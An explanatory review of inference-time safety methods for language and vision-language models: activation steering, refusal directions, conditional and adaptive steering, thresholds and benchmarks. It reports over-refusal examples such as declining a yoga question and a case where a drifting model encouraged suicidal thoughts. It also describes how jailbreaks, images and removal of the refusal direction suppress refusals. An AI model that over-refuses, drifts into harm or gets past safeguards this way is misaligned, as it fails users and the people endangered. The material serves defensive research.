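# Inference-time safety interventions in language and vision-language models: activation steering, step-level verification and their reliability

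## How a model generates text and where it can be corrected

A language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, and these stay fixed afterwards. An inference-time safety intervention changes the model's output during generation ("inference" means running a trained model) without changing the weights. The two main types are activation steering, which edits the numbers the model computes internally as it produces each word, and verifier-guided generation, which uses a separate scorer to judge partial or complete outputs and then blocks, revises or reselects them. Researchers have tried both on text-only models and on vision-language models, which take images as well as text and produce text.

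The usual alternative is more training. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to change a finished model's behaviour. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on new examples, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the intermediate computation. An operator can switch off a prompt or a steering edit at any moment, while fine-tuning is hard to undo. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that fine-tuning requires a lot of data and computing, can overwrite things the model knew, and is impossible without access to the weights.

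### One step of generation

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampling rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 rounds.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave a description of what happens inside a round that fits steering well. First the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. That vector then goes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, a model from 2020). Each layer takes the vector as its input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. For one token, after layer *n*, it is

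h(n) = h(0) + o(1) + o(2) + … + o(n)

where h(0) is the vector from the lookup and o(k) is what layer *k* added. The activation of a token at a given layer is the list of numbers the model has computed for it there, and in large models that list can run to tens of thousands of entries. Part of each layer, called attention, carries information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the current one, which is how the tenth word of an answer can depend on the third word of the question.

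Because the stream is a plain sum, whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. A vector that an operator adds at layer 20 therefore reaches all later layers in the same way as the model's own contributions.

After the last layer the model converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

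p(i) = exp(s(i)/τ) / Σ exp(s(j)/τ)

Here s(i) is the logit of token *i*, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Suppose that after some harmful request only three tokens are possible, "Sorry", "Sure" and "The", with logits 2, 1 and 0. At τ = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At τ = 0.5 the probability of "Sorry" rises to 87%. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys the rules for picking a token from such a distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "Sorry". Top-k sampling draws from the *k* most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group whose probabilities reach a chosen total. The choice of rule affects safety, because if the model samples from the full distribution at τ = 1, a user who sends this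 request ten times has roughly a 94% chance of seeing "Sure" at least once.

### Images and reasoning traces

Most open vision-language models consist of an ordinary language model with an image reader attached. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*, describe three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a connector maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for text, and the language model processes them together with the text tokens. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, write this as

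y = M([W·E(i), t])

with *i* the image, *t* the text, E the encoder, W the connector, M the language model and *y* the answer. In models of this design the image becomes a run of visual tokens with activations of their own, and generation then proceeds as before. The language model is usually an existing one that has already had safety training, on text.

Before answering, a reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, intermediate text in which it works through the problem. Chain-of-thought prompting, an older technique, produces similar text by asking the model for it. A reasoning model needs no new component to write the trace. It generates the trace token by token, like any other text, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A harmful plan in the trace can therefore shape the answer, but an outside checker can also inspect the trace before the model writes the answer.

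### Four places to intervene

The first place to correct a model's output is the context, meaning all the text the model uses to compute the next token. An operator can add a safety instruction to the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message) or rewrite the user's question. Both methods only require sending text, so they also work on closed commercial models. An operator can also insert text partway through an answer. *CARE* (Hu, Huang et al., 2025) withholds the newest tokens from the user while a guard model checks them. If the guard flags the text, the system deletes the withheld tokens and has the model write a short self-criticism in their place, beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized", and then continue the answer. This requires control over the running generation, which a plain chat interface does not give.

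A steering method changes the model's activations by adding a vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer, or removing one, for some or all tokens. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, do this with hooks, pieces of code that alter the model's internal state at one layer as it processes each token. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, but it requires access to them because whoever steers must run the layers themselves. Only the company that operates a closed model can therefore steer it. This is one reason why most published experiments use open-weight models, often with 3 to 10 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 that Herbster and colleagues steer is at the large end.

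Between the last layer and the sampling rule a method can change the token probabilities. Contrastive decoding runs a second model alongside the first, one that writes harmful text readily, and subtracts a multiple of its logits:

new logits = main model's logits − α × second model's logits

Tokens with high probability under the harmful model become less likely, and α controls the size of the reduction. The method needs the logits at every step. Welleck and colleagues observed in 2024 that commercial interfaces increasingly withhold next-token probabilities, for practical and security reasons, and offer settings such as temperature instead.

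The fourth place is the choice among candidates. In best-of-N, the simplest form, the model writes N complete answers and a scorer picks one. This requires only text access and a scorer, and takes about N times the computation of generating one answer. Choosing among partial answers or single reasoning steps also requires that the model can continue from a given half-finished text. An output filter is the limiting case, in which there is only one candidate and the filter either releases or blocks it. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) called filtering the most widely used defence in production. They also repeated a warning that a model a user has already subverted can help that user get past the filter, for instance by writing its answer in an encoded form.

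Other authors classify these methods differently. Pan and colleagues sort them by whether they act before, during or after decoding, which puts steering and changes to the logits in one class. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) also groups these two, but treats safety classifiers separately, as auxiliary models between the user and the language model. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) sorts methods by the access they require. Standard training methods need the weights, some inference-time methods need the logits, and prompt optimisation needs only the input. Access is probably the more useful division for someone deciding what to deploy, because it rules out methods they cannot use before they compare how well the rest work.

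### What safety training misses

Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, but that training does not necessarily remove the underlying knowledge. Gong and colleagues argue that a model originally trained on prohibited material may still be able to answer forbidden questions, and that safety training only blocks access to this ability. A jailbreak is an input designed to obtain help the model would otherwise refuse. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) formulates jailbreaking as a search for a prompt that leads the model to give an answer that a judge labels as meeting a given harmful goal. People do this by hand, by having another model rephrase a refused request, or by running an optimiser over the prompt's tokens.

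Later training can also weaken a model's safety. Herbster and colleagues collect evidence that fine-tuning can do this even when the new data are harmless, and that fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can produce bad behaviour in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A filter on user prompts will not catch this, because nothing is wrong with the prompt. They also build on a 2025 finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A trick that gets the model to begin with "Sure" can therefore bypass much of that protection. Herbster and colleagues conclude that a defence should act throughout generation, which steering and step-by-step checking can both do.

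Adding an image can also make a model more likely to give harmful answers. Li and colleagues gave harmful instructions to LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model that later defence papers still use for testing. With text alone, it gave harmful answers to 26% of them, slightly fewer than the language model inside it (29%). This rose to 54% with a blank image and 68% with a harmful image on the same subject. The blank image's effect is surprising and may not be general, since GPT-4V's rate went from 4.8% to 3.9% with the same image. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which used other questions and another judge, found that LLaVA-1.5 mostly refused or warned when the picture was unrelated to the request, but that attacks succeeded much more often when it was relevant.

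The two studies agree on relevant images. Liu and colleagues suspect that such images activate the part of the model shaped by training on image-text data, which usually contain no safety examples. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) offer a more specific explanation in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B "How can I make the item in the image?" with pictures of ordinary objects and of weapons. The model put little attention on the object in either case, and its activations for the safe and unsafe versions were hard to tell apart. A short text description of the image made them easier to separate. Text attacks also remain a problem. In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that jailbreaks written for text-only models also worked on vision-language models, whether the accompanying image was blank, noise or a random photograph.

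Run-time interventions can close these gaps only when the defender runs the model, because someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the interventions out.

### Attack success and over-refusal

The standard measure of danger is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or jailbreaks that yield a harmful output. Mazeika and colleagues define it as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(x(i)), y)

where the x(i) are N test prompts aimed at a harmful behaviour *y*, f(x(i)) is the model's output, and the judge *c* returns 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The judge is normally another model, and judges differ: in a comparison by Chao and colleagues, simple string matching agreed with human experts on 56% of cases and Llama-3-70B on 91%.

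Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which a model refuses harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Llama 2 model that declined to say where to buy a can of coke. A model that refuses every prompt would have an attack success rate of zero, and the paper describes such a model as "perfectly harmless but also completely useless".

The attack success rate alone cannot show whether an intervention is worthwhile. For example, a model tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts might give harmful outputs to 40 of the harmful ones and refuse 5 of the harmless ones, for an attack success rate of 40% and an over-refusal rate of 5%. If an intervention changes these rates to 10% and 15%, it prevents 30 harmful outputs on this test and adds 10 refusals of harmless prompts. But if the model serves 10,000 requests of which 1% are harmful, the same rates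 mean 30 fewer harmful outputs and 990 more refusals of harmless requests. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if the harmful outputs are weapons instructions, but not if they are rude jokes.

Reducing unsafe answers can make a model refuse more safe prompts. When Röttger and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, it fully refused only 0.8% of safe prompts but complied with even the most unsafe ones. Adding a safety instruction to the system prompt reduced the unsafe answers but raised full refusals of safe prompts to 9.6%. An intervention can also make answers worse without causing refusals. Hu and colleagues applied contrastive decoding to every token on Qwen2.5-7B and cut harmful responses from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score for responses that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to nearly zero. A fair test therefore needs harmful prompts, harmless prompts that look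 harmful, and a check that ordinary answers are still good.

Seven test sets recur in this research. JailbreakBench and XSTest include harmless prompts, so they can measure over-refusal. The other five mainly measure attack success.

- JailbreakBench, from Chao and colleagues, has 100 harmful behaviours and 100 harmless ones on matching topics.
- HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 harmful behaviours, of which 400 are text only and 110 involve an image.
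- XSTest, from Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.
- JailbreakV-28K, from Luo and colleagues, has 20,000 text jailbreaks paired with images and 8,000 image-based attacks, across 16 safety policies.
- HADES, from Li and colleagues, is an image attack with a set of 750 harmful instructions in five scenarios, each with a matching image.
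- FigStep, from Gong and colleagues, is an attack that shows the harmful request as text inside an image; its question set, SafeBench, has 500 questions on ten topics.
- MM-SafetyBench, from Liu and colleagues, has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios with three images each, which makes 5,040 pairs.

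## Computing a steering vector and adding it to the model

When two groups of prompts differ in a way that matters for the answer, such as whether they ask for something harmful, a language model's activations for the two groups tend to differ along a consistent direction. To use activation steering, an operator can estimate this direction from a few hundred examples and then shift the activations of any new prompt along it. The simplest way to estimate the direction is to average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other, which requires no training.

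### The basic procedure

The operator first collects two contrasting sets of prompts. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used 128 harmful instructions and 128 everyday ones, such as a request to describe two benefits of going to college. The vector also captures any other consistent difference between the sets, so if the harmful prompts were all longer, it would partly represent length. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead sorts prompts by whether the model refused them.

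The operator then runs the model on every prompt and records the activation at one layer and one token position, usually near the end of the prompt. Chat models wrap the user's message in a fixed template whose last few tokens come between the message and the answer. Since attention draws only on earlier tokens, the activations at these last tokens can reflect the whole request.

Subtracting one set's average from the other's gives the steering vector. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, write it as

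d = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h

where the first sum runs over D⁺, the activations recorded with the target behaviour present, and the second over D⁻, those recorded without it. Whatever is peculiar to a single prompt mostly averages out, leaving the difference that the sets share.

During generation, the operator's code adds a multiple of the vector to the activation *h* at the chosen layer:

h' = h + λd

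The number λ is the steering strength, and a negative λ steers in the opposite direction. Arditi and colleagues add the vector at every token position, including in the prompt, whereas *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) adds it only at positions after the prompt.

An operator can also remove a direction:

h' = h − (h·d̂)d̂

Here d̂ is *d* divided by its length, and h·d̂ is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add the results), which measures how far *h* extends along the direction. Subtracting that much of d̂ from *h* leaves an activation with no component along *d*. Removal does not require choosing a strength. Researchers use it to reduce an unwanted tendency, such as bias, and to test whether a behaviour depends on a direction.

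### A worked example

Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the harmful prompts have a mean activation of (2, 0, 1) and the harmless ones a mean of (0, 0, 1). Then

d = (2, 0, 1) − (0, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 0)

and, since this vector has length 2, d̂ = (1, 0, 0). The third entry is the same in both means and drops out.

A new prompt has the activation h = (0.5, 1, 1). Adding the vector at λ = 1 gives (2.5, 1, 1), and at λ = 0.5 it gives (1.5, 1, 1). For removal, the dot product is 0.5×1 + 1×0 + 1×0 = 0.5, so

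h' = (0.5, 1, 1) − 0.5 × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 1)

Neither operation changes the second and third entries, which might carry the topic or the language of the prompt.

A safety method can add a vector that points from harmless to harmful because developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Moving an activation towards the harmful average therefore makes a refusal more likely. Wang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, unsafe from safe, so their vectors point towards safety. Readers need to know what the two sets contained to interpret the sign of a steering vector.

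Both formulas can move an activation too far. In the example, if a prompt already has the activation (2, 0, 1), adding *d* moves it to (4, 0, 1), twice as far from the harmless mean as a typical harmful prompt. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises plain addition for ignoring how much of the behaviour the model already shows. Removal sets the component along *d* to zero, which is the harmless average only because of the numbers in the example. If the means were (5, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 1), the direction would be the same, but removal would put the activation well outside both groups. The paper's alternative, affine concept editing, removes the component and then resets it relative to the average of the examples without the behaviour.

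### Choosing the layer, position and strength

No formula gives the best layer or token position, so researchers compute a vector for each combination and test each one. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the user's message, which makes 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested their candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. To save time, they measured only the probability that the first token would be one that typically opens a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot", instead of generating whole answers.

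Adding a candidate direction had to make the model refuse harmless prompts. Removing it had to leave the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts almost unchanged, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) below 0.1. The search excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction found there might control the word "I" and have little to do with the request. It then selected the remaining candidate on which refusal depended most. This took about an hour for the largest models, which have 72 billion parameters.

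The best position was the last token of the prompt in nine of the 13 models. The exceptions included both Llama-3 models, where it was the fifth token from the end. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* also uses that position for Llama-3.1-8B. The best layer varied much more. It was layer 14 of 32 in Llama-2 7B, 26 of 40 in Llama-2 13B and 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B, so an operator cannot find the right layer for a large model by scaling up from a small one. For this reason, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) tried every layer in all three sizes.

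*COSMIC* (2025) chooses the layer and direction without using the model's output. This is useful for models that refuse in unusual words, since a search based on "I cannot" would miss those refusals. COSMIC instead compares activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The resulting vectors steered about as well as those from earlier methods.

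A difference in means has a natural scale, because adding it at λ = 1 moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the harmful average. Arditi and colleagues use λ = 1, while others tune λ on validation prompts. For a sense of size, *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), which steers a model to imitate a writer's style, reports vectors 18% to 36% as long as the activations they were added to.

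A steering vector that is too long overwhelms what the residual stream contains about the prompt, and the text becomes incoherent or repetitive. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection of steered replies, asked Qwen3-8B "Who are you?" while pushing one of its internal units at a time, up and then down. Each push started at 1.25 times the length of a typical activation and was reduced to 1.0, 0.75 and then 0.5 if the replies remained incoherent. The 884,736 cases took 1,891,603 replies, an average of more than one retry per case. These pushes are several times longer than the style vectors, so the failure rate is weak evidence about moderate steering.

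Changing a vector's strength can also change what it does. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was writing with negative sentiment. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards a third, unrelated task. Hewitt constructed these vectors to behave this way, and he accepts that some directions may be well behaved, but his results undermine the assumption that doubling λ gives twice as much of the same behaviour, or that adding a privacy vector to a violence vector protects against both. An operator therefore has to test the strength and combination that will be used. Some newer methods also adjust the strength to each prompt.

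### Where the direction can come from

Activation Addition, the earliest contrast method, uses a single pair of prompts. It subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of the other and adds the result at one token position, according to a short survey in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). A pair such as "love" and "hate" is enough to change the sentiment of a text, but the vector also contains every other difference between the two prompts.

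Contrastive activation addition reduces this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* introduced the method, in which a pair is usually the same multiple-choice question with two different answers. The arithmetic is the same as in the basic procedure, because with equal numbers of examples the average of the pairwise differences equals the difference between the two averages. The data differ, however, and this can affect the result. Arditi and colleagues noted that vectors from multiple-choice pairs had changed refusal in multiple-choice answers but not in longer text.

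Wang and colleagues give some evidence that the method can work as a defence. They tested it on 1,400 harmful prompts in seven categories, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. It raised the share of prompts on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct avoided a harmful response from 72.43% to 87.14%, a better result than any of the eight other existing steering methods tested, most of which are newer and more complicated. But on prompts that combined several kinds of harm, it slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's score, from 83.28% to 81.69%. Qwen3-8B had less room to improve, though some of the other methods raised its score.

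Principal component analysis finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. An operator can apply it to the differences between the activations of contrasting prompts at one layer, then use the resulting direction to steer the model or to classify new prompts by how far their activations extend along it. Unlike a difference in means, a principal component has no natural length and its sign is arbitrary, so the operator must set both.

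One can also train the vector. The model's weights stay fixed, and an optimiser adjusts only the vector's entries to make the desired answers more likely. Hewitt argues, citing earlier comparisons, that trained vectors steer better than differences in means and do less damage to text quality. The two kinds of vector may also have little in common. In the style-transfer study, vectors computed from contrasts and vectors predicted by a trained network had an average cosine similarity of about −0.04, roughly as expected for unrelated vectors. If that also holds for safety, finding a direction that controls a behaviour does not show that it is the only such direction or the one the model uses.

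Sparse autoencoders start from the model's activations in general instead of from one behaviour. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) defines such an autoencoder by two steps:

z = σ(xW₁ + b₁), x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

The first step turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of features *z*, with σ a simple nonlinear function, and the second rebuilds the activation from those features. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the number of features in use, so each activation becomes a combination of relatively few features. Each feature's row in W₂ is a direction in the model's activation space that ideally represents one recognisable concept. An operator can steer with a single feature or combine many. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes the usual way to combine them, which is to run two sets of contrasting prompts, pick the features whose values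 differ most between the sets, and build a vector from those features. Its tests on Gemma-2-2B used 100 to 1,500 features.

Researchers disagree about whether sparse autoencoders are worth the added complexity. *Steering LLMs?* argues that they can outperform simple baselines, while *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, published six months later, finds no clear advantage in comparable settings and uses a difference in means. The main appeal of sparse autoencoders is probably that someone can inspect a feature before using it, although the list of features may be incomplete.

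In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic proposed taking steering vectors from a model's own neurons, which requires no labelled examples or further training. Besides attention, each layer contains a block of neurons, 12,288 per layer in Qwen3-8B. A neuron computes one number from the current activation, multiplies a fixed vector by it and adds the result to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". The vector's contribution normally depends on the context, but an operator can add the same vector in any context.

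Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons in open-weight models, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, automatically written descriptions of the neuron, and a readout of what its vector contributes to the output. The neurons' vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did, which makes them an alternative that takes little compute. They did less well at detecting harmful text, where they beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples.

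The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examines what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This bears on the usual objection to neurons, which is that one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so pushing it would have unrelated effects. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both a question about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels, but it promotes the name "John" in each case (the tool is John the Ripper). These findings describe neurons in normal operation, and pushing a neuron hard can have stranger results. In the *Neuron Persona Library*, 34,220 of the replies, including "I am a smallpox virus," described the speaker as someone or something other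 than an AI.

Comparisons across these sources are hard to interpret because the methods also differ in other ways. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Two methods that compute a difference in means and then remove that direction, one of them affine concept editing, had the strongest effects on bias and on the handling of harmful requests. The test on harmful requests measured how far steering could change a model's refusals, not whether it made the model safer. No method was best for hallucination. Contrastive activation addition and principal components improved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on factual questions by 50% relative to its baseline, but steering had little effect on the same problem in the other two models. Contrastive activation addition also starts from a difference in means, but it adds the vector,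 and the methods intervened at different layers and tokens. The advantage of the two removal methods may therefore come from how they apply the vector as much as from how they compute it.

### The refusal direction

In the best-known application of these methods, Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found a single direction in each that controls refusal. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless instructions they normally answered. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The same direction can also be used to suppress refusal, which makes it a security risk in models with public weights.

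Arditi and colleagues also used the direction to study a jailbreak, an optimised string of tokens that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing a harmful request when appended to it. The string reduced the activations' component along the refusal direction to about the level seen for harmless requests, while a random string of the same length did not. This suggests that steering might work against jailbreaks because it can restore the signal that the attack weakened, but the evidence comes from one small model and one string.

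They described their work as an existence proof and left open whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as "harm" or "danger". *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two of the main later revisions to this account. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a harmfulness direction, read from the user's instruction, from a refusal direction, read from the template tokens that follow it. Some jailbreaks remove the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that many directions, which together form a cone in activation space, can each control refusal.

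*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining because a request is unsafe, because the model lacks the ability, or because the question is too vague. The directions differ, with the safety-related ones closer to one another than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. An analysis with sparse autoencoders suggests that all refusals share a core set of features, while other features shape how a particular refusal sounds.

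The original claim therefore holds up better for control than for representation, since one direction is enough to change whether a model refuses but does not fully capture how the model represents harm and refusal. Because of the shared trade-off, defenders cannot avoid over-refusal just by choosing a more specific refusal direction.

Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested the idea on a different kind of model. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made of blanks and fills them in over a series of steps, working on many positions at once. Using the same kinds of prompts as Arditi and colleagues, they found a direction that influences refusal in each of three such models. In LLaDA-8B-Instruct, intervening on it reduced the refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts from 97% to 0%. The effect was much smaller in MMaDA-8B-MixCoT,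 which refused only 26% before the intervention. They did not test the other half of the original result, that adding the direction makes a model refuse harmless requests.

Diffusion models read the whole input at once and fill in the output over a series of steps. As a result, template tokens before the user's message gave directions about as effective as those after it, and intervening in the first few steps mattered most, while intervening only in the last few did little. The direction carried over between English and Chinese within LLaDA, which suggests that it does not depend on the wording of refusals in one language. But applying LLaDA's direction to Llama-3-8B, an ordinary token-by-token model, changed neither the refusal rate nor the safety score.

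## Deciding when and how strongly to steer

If an operator adds a refusal vector for every prompt, the model refuses more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Qwen 1.5 Chat, steered this way, declined to name two countries that use the euro. Better methods have a milder form of the same problem. In tests by Wang and colleagues, contrastive activation addition more than halved the harmful responses of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the steered model scored 85.0% on XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 96.0% under a method that adapts to each prompt.

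The remedies all first measure some property of the model's activations, then use the result to determine whether to steer, how strongly, or in which direction.

### Steering only when a test calls for it

Conditional steering, as Lee and colleagues designed it, uses two vectors. One is an ordinary refusal vector. The other, the condition vector, separates harmful from harmless prompts, and the code uses it only for detection. While the model processes the prompt, the code computes

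s = |h·c| / (|h| |c|)

where *h* is the activation at a chosen layer and *c* is the condition vector. This is their cosine similarity with the sign ignored (in practice the code also applies a squashing function, to make the test more predictable). If *s* falls on the chosen side of a threshold θ, the code adds the refusal vector from then on. Otherwise it leaves the activations alone.

To compute the condition vector, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with an everyday instruction. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups, and for whether to steer above or below that threshold, since layers differ in how they represent the same condition. For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the code checks layer 7 and steers if the similarity is below 0.048.

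They tested the method on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B without steering refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. Steering brought three models with weak refusal training to roughly the level of a better-trained one. But the harmless prompts were everyday instructions, so these results are weak evidence of how steered models treat harmless prompts that look harmful.

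An operator can also combine conditions, for example to make the model refuse prompts that resemble either hate speech or a request for legal advice. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except one topic, which could suit a health assistant. This worked on categories that Lee and colleagues had not used to build the vectors, and it worked better when the permitted topic was distinctive. Rules can conflict, though, and adding refusals for some topics while removing them for others made the added refusals less reliable.

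### What a threshold trades away

*Reactivating Alignment* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that scores text by how far its activations extend along the refusal direction. The defence sets its threshold two standard deviations above the average score of harmless prompts, so that about 97.5% of them fall below it. This limits needless refusals, but the number of harmful prompts that get through depends on how much higher they score than harmless ones.

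Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful prompts follow the same curve centred on 3. The model refuses every prompt that scores above the threshold and answers the rest. Of 10,000 prompts, 100 are harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful requests answered (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 13 |
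| 2 | 16 | 225 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,571 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 prevents 34 harmful answers and adds 212 needless refusals, or about six for each harmful answer prevented. Lowering it again to 1 prevents another 14 harmful answers but adds 1,346 needless refusals, or nearly 100 for each.

A threshold can work less well in use than in testing for two reasons. First, a jailbreak may lower the scores of harmful prompts. In the example, if it lowers their average from 3 to 2, half of them fall below a threshold of 2, up from 16%. Second, the mix of prompts can differ. Lee and colleagues chose their thresholds on data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but most deployed models receive far more harmless ones.

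### Setting the strength for each prompt

*AdaSteer* (2025) calculates two steering strengths for each prompt, whereas a simple on/off switch steers a borderline prompt as strongly as an obviously harmful one. One strength multiplies a rejection vector, which makes refusal more likely. The other multiplies a harmfulness vector, which the method uses to counteract the rejection vector on prompts the model should answer.

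*PatchBench* (2026) explains how the method sets them. The code measures the activation's position along each of the two directions, *p* and *q*, and puts these into two straight-line formulas:

rejection strength = w₁p + b₁, compliance strength = w₂q + b₂

To fit the first formula, the developers take harmful prompts that the model answered and find how strong a push each needs to make the model refuse. To fit the second, they take harmless prompts that the model refused because of the rejection vector alone, and find the push that restores the original answer. The second formula corrects over-refusal directly, but only for prompts similar to those used in fitting.

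*AdaSteer* reports that its method defended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against seven kinds of jailbreak better than the baselines did, with little effect on harmless prompts. Another option, null-space projection, constrains the edit so that typical harmless activations barely change.

The length of a steering vector is also an imperfect measure of its strength. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, point out that two vectors of equal length can have very different effects on the next-token probabilities. Their method searches for vectors that raise a reward score while penalising the change in those probabilities. Raising every logit by the same amount, for example, incurs no penalty because the probabilities stay the same. The method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of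 model and task, but the tasks were writing preferred answers and code, and the method remains untested on harmful requests.

### Keeping activations within a normal range

Some harmful behaviour begins when a model slips out of the helpful character its developers trained it to adopt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), several of them at Anthropic, looked for a direction in the model's activations that tracks this slip. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant. They then subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the model's ordinary answers. The resulting direction, the assistant axis, points towards the model's default character.

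Activations stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks but moved away when users were emotionally distressed or pressed the model about its own nature. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. A filter for malicious requests could easily miss this because the user made none.

Activation capping limits the drift. At each chosen layer, the code applies

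h' = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where *v* is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the limit. Despite the name, τ works as a floor. With τ = 5, an activation that extends 3 units along the axis gets a push of 2 units, and one that extends 7 units stays as it was. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the values in their role-playing data, which was also close to the average for ordinary assistant answers. One layer was not enough. The best settings capped eight of the 64 layers in Qwen3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

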